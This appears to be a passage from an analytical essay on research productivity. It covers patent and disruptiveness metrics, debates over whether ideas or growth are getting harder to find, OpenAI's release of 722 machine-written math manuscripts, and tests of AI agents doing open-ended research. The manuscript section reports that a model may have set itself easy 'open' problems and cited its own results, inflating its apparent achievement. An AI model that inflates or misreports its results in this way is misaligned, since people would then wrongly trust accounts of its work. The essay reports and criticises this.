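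Benjamin Jones found that teams have grown larger, which explains part of any fall in patents per inventor. The measure also leaves out researchers who never appear on a patent. Suppose 50 of a company's 100 researchers share 50 patents, and later 90 of its 100 researchers share 75 patents. Patents per inventor have fallen from 1 to 0.83, while patents per researcher have risen from 0.5 to 0.75. A decline in patents per inventor is therefore good evidence of more teamwork but weaker evidence that research has become less productive.

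### Disruptiveness and missing references

In a 2023 paper in Nature, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure the character of new work instead of its quantity by analyzing 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. According to *In search of innovative potential*, they found that average disruptiveness had declined continuously since the Second World War in every broad field of science.

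A disruptive paper, by their definition, makes later researchers stop citing the work that came before it. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak disruption in scientific careers* gives the formula:

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Of the later papers, nᵢ cite the new paper but none of its references, nⱼ cite both, and nₖ cite only its references. The score, D, runs from −1 to 1. Suppose six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only its references. Then D = (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. If one cites only the new paper, six cite both and three cite only its references, D = (1 − 6) / 10 = −0.5, because researchers treat the new paper as an addition to the older work.

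Missing records can inflate the score. If a database does not list a paper's references, no later paper can count as citing them, so nⱼ and nₖ are both zero. In the 0.4 example, the two papers that cite both the paper and its references would move into the first group, and D would rise to 8 / 8 = 1, the highest possible score.

Holst and co-authors argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that records without references cause the reported decline. These records are more common among older works, and most of the original documents do contain references. For example, if complete records score 0 on average and records without references score 1, a drop in the share without references from 20 percent in one decade to 5 percent in a later one lowers average disruptiveness from 0.2 to 0.05, even though science hasn't changed.

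Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) with a statistical model that separates the effect of missing references from the effect of the year. Papers with no recorded references score 0.69 higher on disruptiveness, and patents 0.54 higher. After allowing for this, they still find a decline, with papers scoring significantly lower by the late 1960s than at the end of World War II.

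But the remaining decline in those years is very small. The score for papers is 0.013 lower in 1969 than in 1945, on a scale from −1 to 1. The effect of missing references is more than 50 times as large, so a drop of only two percentage points in the share of records without references would lower the raw average by the same amount. The reply's control also can't correct for partly complete records. If a database has half of an old paper's references, some later papers that cite both the paper and its missing references will seem to cite only the paper, which raises its score.

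Complete reference lists can also affect the trend. A paper that cites more earlier work has more references for others to cite, so nₖ tends to grow. If 40 more papers cited only the references in the first example, D would fall from 0.4 to 0.08, although researchers used the new paper exactly as before. This makes it hard to tell how much of the fall in disruptiveness comes from changes in science and how much from changes in how scientists cite and how databases record citations. Even if average disruptiveness really fell, the number of disruptive papers each year could stay steady if the total number of papers grew.

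### Whether ideas or growth became harder to find

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) present the most direct recent challenge to Bloom and colleagues in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They split research productivity into two steps, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth, and examined each with 45 years of data on patenting by all US firms. They measure ideas by patents.

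"Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas" found no general decline in how well research produces ideas, as measured by patents. The average number of patents per unit of research input rose, and the percentage increase in patents associated with a 1 percent increase in research stayed flat or rose. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and the strength of this link hardly changed. However, the growth that remains after accounting for patents fell.

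Suppose, for example, that a firm's annual growth rate is 2 percent plus a tenth of the growth rate of its patents. If its patents grow by 10 percent, the firm grows by 3 percent. If the 2 percent then drops to 1 percent for some reason unrelated to its research, the firm grows by 2 percent, although it produces as many new ideas as before and each has the same effect. With constant research spending, Bloom and colleagues' measure of research productivity would fall by a third.

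The main doubt about this result is whether patents measured ideas as well in 2020 as they did in 1980, given the spread of strategic patenting. Fort and colleagues partly address this in the first version of the paper, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), where they found little evidence of a decline in high-quality patenting common to all firms. The steady link between patents and growth also suggests that patents haven't become worthless.

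However, that link comes from comparing firms, so it may not reflect a change that affects them all. In the invented case, suppose every firm starts to file 5 percent more patents each year for the same ideas. Firms with faster patent growth would still grow faster than the others by the same amount as before, but the growth left over after accounting for patents would fall by half a percentage point. Part of the decline that Fort and colleagues attribute to other causes could therefore come from inflation in the number of patents.

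*The Rising Returns to R&D (2025)* compares manufacturers' research spending directly with their productivity, using US Census Bureau data from 1976 to 2018 instead of patents. The effect of research on a firm's productivity rose sharply over the period. Because overall productivity growth was nonetheless stagnant, the paper concludes that research must become obsolete faster than it used to, and it finds signs of growing rivalry between firms.

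Faster obsolescence can greatly increase the research a firm needs to maintain its knowledge. A firm that spends $15 million a year on research and loses 15 percent of the value of its accumulated knowledge each year can maintain a stock worth $100 million. If it loses 30 percent a year, the same spending maintains only $50 million. The firm would have to double its research to maintain the original stock, even if its scientists were as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues mentioned a similar possibility, that established firms may be spending more to defend their market position. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

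These economists all accept that US research has grown much faster than productivity. They disagree about why, and partly about what an idea is. Bloom and colleagues define an idea by the growth it produces, so ideas become harder to find by definition when growth per researcher falls. Fort and colleagues count patents, so ideas can stay plentiful while growth slows. Bloom and colleagues thought a title about exponential growth getting harder to achieve would be more accurate than their own, and Fort and colleagues chose a similar one.

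The decline is harder to attribute to market conditions when output is measured physically. Transistors on a chip and bushels per acre don't depend on how well a company sells its products, and each percentage point of growth in either took far more research in the 2000s than around 1970. Duplicated work between rivals could account for part of this increase, but the new papers don't show that it accounts for most of it. The question is still open for the wider economy. Fort and colleagues' 2026 version appeared only in May, as a working paper.

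The answer affects how much adding researchers would help. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the way to speed up growth is to add researchers, human or artificial. If Fort and colleagues are right, more researchers would still produce more ideas and some more growth, but wouldn't remove whatever has been holding back the rest of the growth.

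## When machines do the inventing

Artificial researchers would add to research effort without adding to the population. John Smart made a version of this point in 2005, when he defended the idea of accelerating progress by arguing that machines were already doing much of the innovating, unseen by historians.

### Smart's defense

Smart's Acceleration Studies Foundation lists his review in its *Articles and Books* as *Measuring Innovation in an Accelerating World* and calls the decline in innovation "apparent". Smart offered two explanations for the decline.

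In his review of Huebner's paper, Smart suggested that human-initiated innovation, like energy use and population growth, levels off as incomes rise and technology becomes more intelligent. Once technology meets people's needs, they care less about developing more of it and turn to personal growth. He drew on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and safety up to esteem and self-fulfillment. People who already have housing and transport, he wrote, now pursue innovations that are hard to quantify, in areas such as social interaction, status and entertainment.

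The other explanation is that progress has moved into automated design and computation. Smart asked Adler to think of the computation that goes into designing a modern car, running its supply chain and automating its production. He said such computations have become "so incremental and abstract that we no longer see them as innovations." He expected a Singularity between 2040 and 2080, so he thought the real pace of change was rising while the visible part shrank.

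A program might compare 10,000 shapes for a door panel and pick one that is 2 percent lighter. No chronicler would record the choice, but 35 such savings in a row would halve the panel's weight. Huebner's reply that a change chroniclers don't notice is probably minor is true of each saving but not of all 35 together.

### What could have refuted him

No list of events could have refuted Smart, because a rising count would have supported acceleration directly, and he could explain a falling count by saying that the innovations were hidden. But his explanations also have consequences that don't depend on lists.

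Bloom and colleagues found that research effort in the United States grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, far faster than its population. Buera and colleagues found that its innovations per head have risen for more than two centuries. If rich people lost interest in developing technology, rich countries would put less effort into it. The American figures better fit the view of a commenter in a 2005 MetaFilter discussion of Smart's review, who thought people would keep inventing new needs.

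The timing of the decline weakens the argument about machines. Huebner's fitted rate fell from 16.1 events per billion people in 1873 to 13.1 in 1950, when computers designed almost nothing, and then to 6.0 in 2000. Hidden computation could explain at most the fall after 1950, about 70 percent of the total.

Productivity is a more direct test. If software plans a supply chain so well that the same car takes less labor and equipment to make, total factor productivity rises, whether or not anyone notices the invention. Unnoticed acceleration should have sped up productivity growth, but productivity grew more slowly in the 2000s than in the 1930s. Smart could answer that productivity statistics miss free digital services and improvements in quality, and he told Adler that "we're not measuring that very well." The complaint is fair, but his claim remains untested until someone names a measure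 that would capture the missing progress.

Huebner listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the innovation rate again. AI could raise the rate permanently if the human brain is the limit, but only temporarily if technology has an economic limit.

### Why events per person stops measuring difficulty

Huebner took the falling rate of innovation per person to mean that it had become harder for the average person to develop a new technology. That inference holds only if people do all the inventing. Once machines do part of it, the rate also depends on the number of machines. The table shows a hypothetical world of 8 billion people in which every innovation becomes twice as hard to make.

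| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used for research (units) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Events that people produce | 40 | 20 |
| Events that machines produce | 2 | 100 |
| Events per billion people | 5.3 | 15 |
| Machine events per unit of computing | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The rate per person almost triples even though the difficulty has doubled. Output per unit of computing reflects the difficulty correctly in this example because the machines don't improve. Real machines do improve, and a better model may need a tenth of the computing to solve the same problem. Output per unit of computing then rises even though the problems are as hard as before.

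Total research spending is a broader divisor because it includes salaries, computing and the cost of training the models. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million on salaries and gets 20 results a year. If it adds $10 million of computing and gets 30, output per researcher rises by 50 percent but output per dollar falls by 25 percent. Bloom and colleagues' measure can already handle this case because it counts the computing as extra researchers. It shows how much progress a given amount of resources produces, which is closer than events per person to what Huebner wanted to know.

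Published costs for AI research usually leave out part of the spending. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that the computing to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its commercial prices, or about $200 each. The estimate excludes the cost of training the model and of the people who prepared the manuscripts with its help.

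### Seven hundred manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 "families". A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it said the average result used as much computing as about three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro.

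If the model spent three hours on every problem, including those it failed to solve, it spent about 32 hours per published family. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that a three-hour result costs $100 to $1,000, which would put the cost per published family at $1,100 to $11,000. Even the higher figure is small compared with a mathematician's salary for the months or years such problems often take.

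The size of the achievement depends heavily on what one counts. The last column shows the sum of each number and the 23 events that Huebner's curve implies for 2024, divided by that year's population.

| What a chronicler might count | Number | Innovation rate if all entered the list (events per billion people) |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 722 | 92 |
| Families of results | 372 | 49 |
| Problems that OpenAI claims to have solved fully | about 234 | 32 |
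| Main results with a computer-checked proof | about 156 | 22 |
| Problems on an AI-ranked list of the top 500 in mathematics | 90 | 14 |
| Results of the highest theoretical interest, according to Leech and colleagues | at least 3 | 3.2 |

Huebner's rate peaked at 16.1 in the nineteenth century. One company's release could take the world far past that record or leave it close to his "dark ages point", depending on the compiler's standard for what counts as an innovation. His curve implies only about 36 events in all of science and technology for the year 2000, so historians as selective as Bunch and Hellemans would probably include only a few of these results.

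Mathematicians found mistakes in OpenAI's manuscripts within a day of their release. The company withdrew three of them because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three and affected the other two, and that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics.

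One error could invalidate three manuscripts because the results depend on one another. A 62-page manuscript in the release addresses whether an algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. Counting such results as separate innovations overstates the independent evidence for them.

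For about 42 percent of the main results, OpenAI supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the release to prove correct or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He worries most about the roughly 216 results without such proofs. The model spent about three hours on each result, but if a specialist needed two weeks to check each one, checking all 216 would take one person more than eight years.

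Lean checks whether a conclusion follows, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, though a different one from the paper's.

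A Lean proof also can't establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that the model had only found solutions that already existed.

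Importance is harder to judge. The most admired manuscript in the October release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the zeros in a certain strip lie on its center line. The manuscript rules out zeros in an eighth of the strip on each side, where mathematicians could previously rule them out only in a thin, narrowing sliver. Leech and colleagues call this unprecedented if true and note that it has a Lean proof, but they see no practical use for it. A historian of mathematics would surely list it as an innovation, even though it would not belong in a count of useful technology.

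Many of the other problems may matter much less. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suggested the model posed some of the questions itself, because they seemed too specific or too contrary to expert opinion for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI didn't respond to a question about this from Scientific American. A model that can choose its own problems can solve a large number of "open" ones by asking questions that nobody had tried to answer. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would let mathematicians measure how its success rate changes with difficulty.

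Automatic measures of influence would also be less reliable. Four other manuscripts in the release cite the zeta result. If a model writes hundreds of papers that build on one another, it can make its own work look influential before any person has used it. Measures that compare wording, like Kelly and colleagues' breakthrough index, have the same weakness when one system writes both the early documents and the later ones that resemble them.

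### Open-ended research

Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a proof has a fixed target and a computer can check it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a harder kind of work. They gave AI agents (language models that can run programs and use the internet on their own) the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. The researchers who wrote the papers knew what work a good answer required, and they graded the agents' answers as they would a conference submission.

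The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Poor research judgment caused the failures. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents started with reasonable hypotheses, then abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. They asked for criticism from AI reviewers, who raised many of the points that the human experts later made. But the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

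Two questions are a small sample, and graders who have already answered a question may prefer their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. They plan more tests with newer models, which may well do better. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents got past almost all of them.

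A conference's acceptance of an AI-written paper is weaker evidence of the system's ability than it seems. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Generating a paper also costs little, so developers can submit many. If each of a system's papers has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 percent chance of at least one acceptance to announce.

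### When automation outruns rising difficulty

Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, describes two opposing forces. Progress seems to be getting harder while population growth slows, so economic growth might eventually come to a halt. Machines that could do everything human inventors do would push the other way. The equation that Bloom and colleagues use can show which force wins:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

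Here β again measures how quickly progress gets harder, but S now includes the research effort of machines as well as people.

Suppose every project requires many steps and machines take over a share f of them at negligible cost. Researchers then spend all their time on the remaining steps, and each finishes 1 / (1 − f) times as many projects. The table assumes a constant number of researchers, technology growth of 1.5 percent a year before automation, and a β of 3.4, slightly above the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues' final version gives for the US economy.

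| Share of steps that machines do | Research effort multiplied by | Growth at first | Growth after 10 years | Eventual level of technology, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 3% | 1.5% | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 15% | 2.5% | 2 times |
| 99% | 100 | 150% | 2.9% | 3.9 times |

A single burst of automation speeds up progress only briefly, because the extra progress makes further progress harder. Even if research became a hundred times faster, growth would be only about 3 percent a decade later. To keep growth at 1.5 percent without adding researchers, research effort would have to rise by 5.1 percent a year, so the share of research steps left to people would have to halve about every 14 years. Halving it every seven years would sustain growth of about 3 percent.

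The steps that machines can't do therefore limit the pace. In software, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity far more than the number of releases. This would be expected if writing code is only part of making a product. If coding is a third of the work, making it instant could raise releases by at most half. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' tests were similarly limited, with plenty of engineering capacity but too little judgment about how to use it.

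Faster growth could sustain itself if better technology also increased research effort. Let each 1 percent improvement in technology raise the effort of machine researchers by λ percent, for example because the same budget buys more computing. If machines do every step, S is proportional to A^λ, so

growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up with no increase in population or spending. If they are equal, growth stays constant, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. For the economy as a whole, if β is 3.4, growth would speed up only if each 1 percent improvement raised machine research effort by more than 3.4 percent.

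Chips need a much lower λ to accelerate, because their β is only 0.2. If doubling the transistors on a chip roughly doubles the computing it does, λ is close to 1, well above that threshold. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers used each generation of computers to design the next, yet transistor counts grew at a steady rate while research effort rose 18-fold. People still chose the designs, ran the experiments and built the factories, so the feedback in the formula was incomplete.
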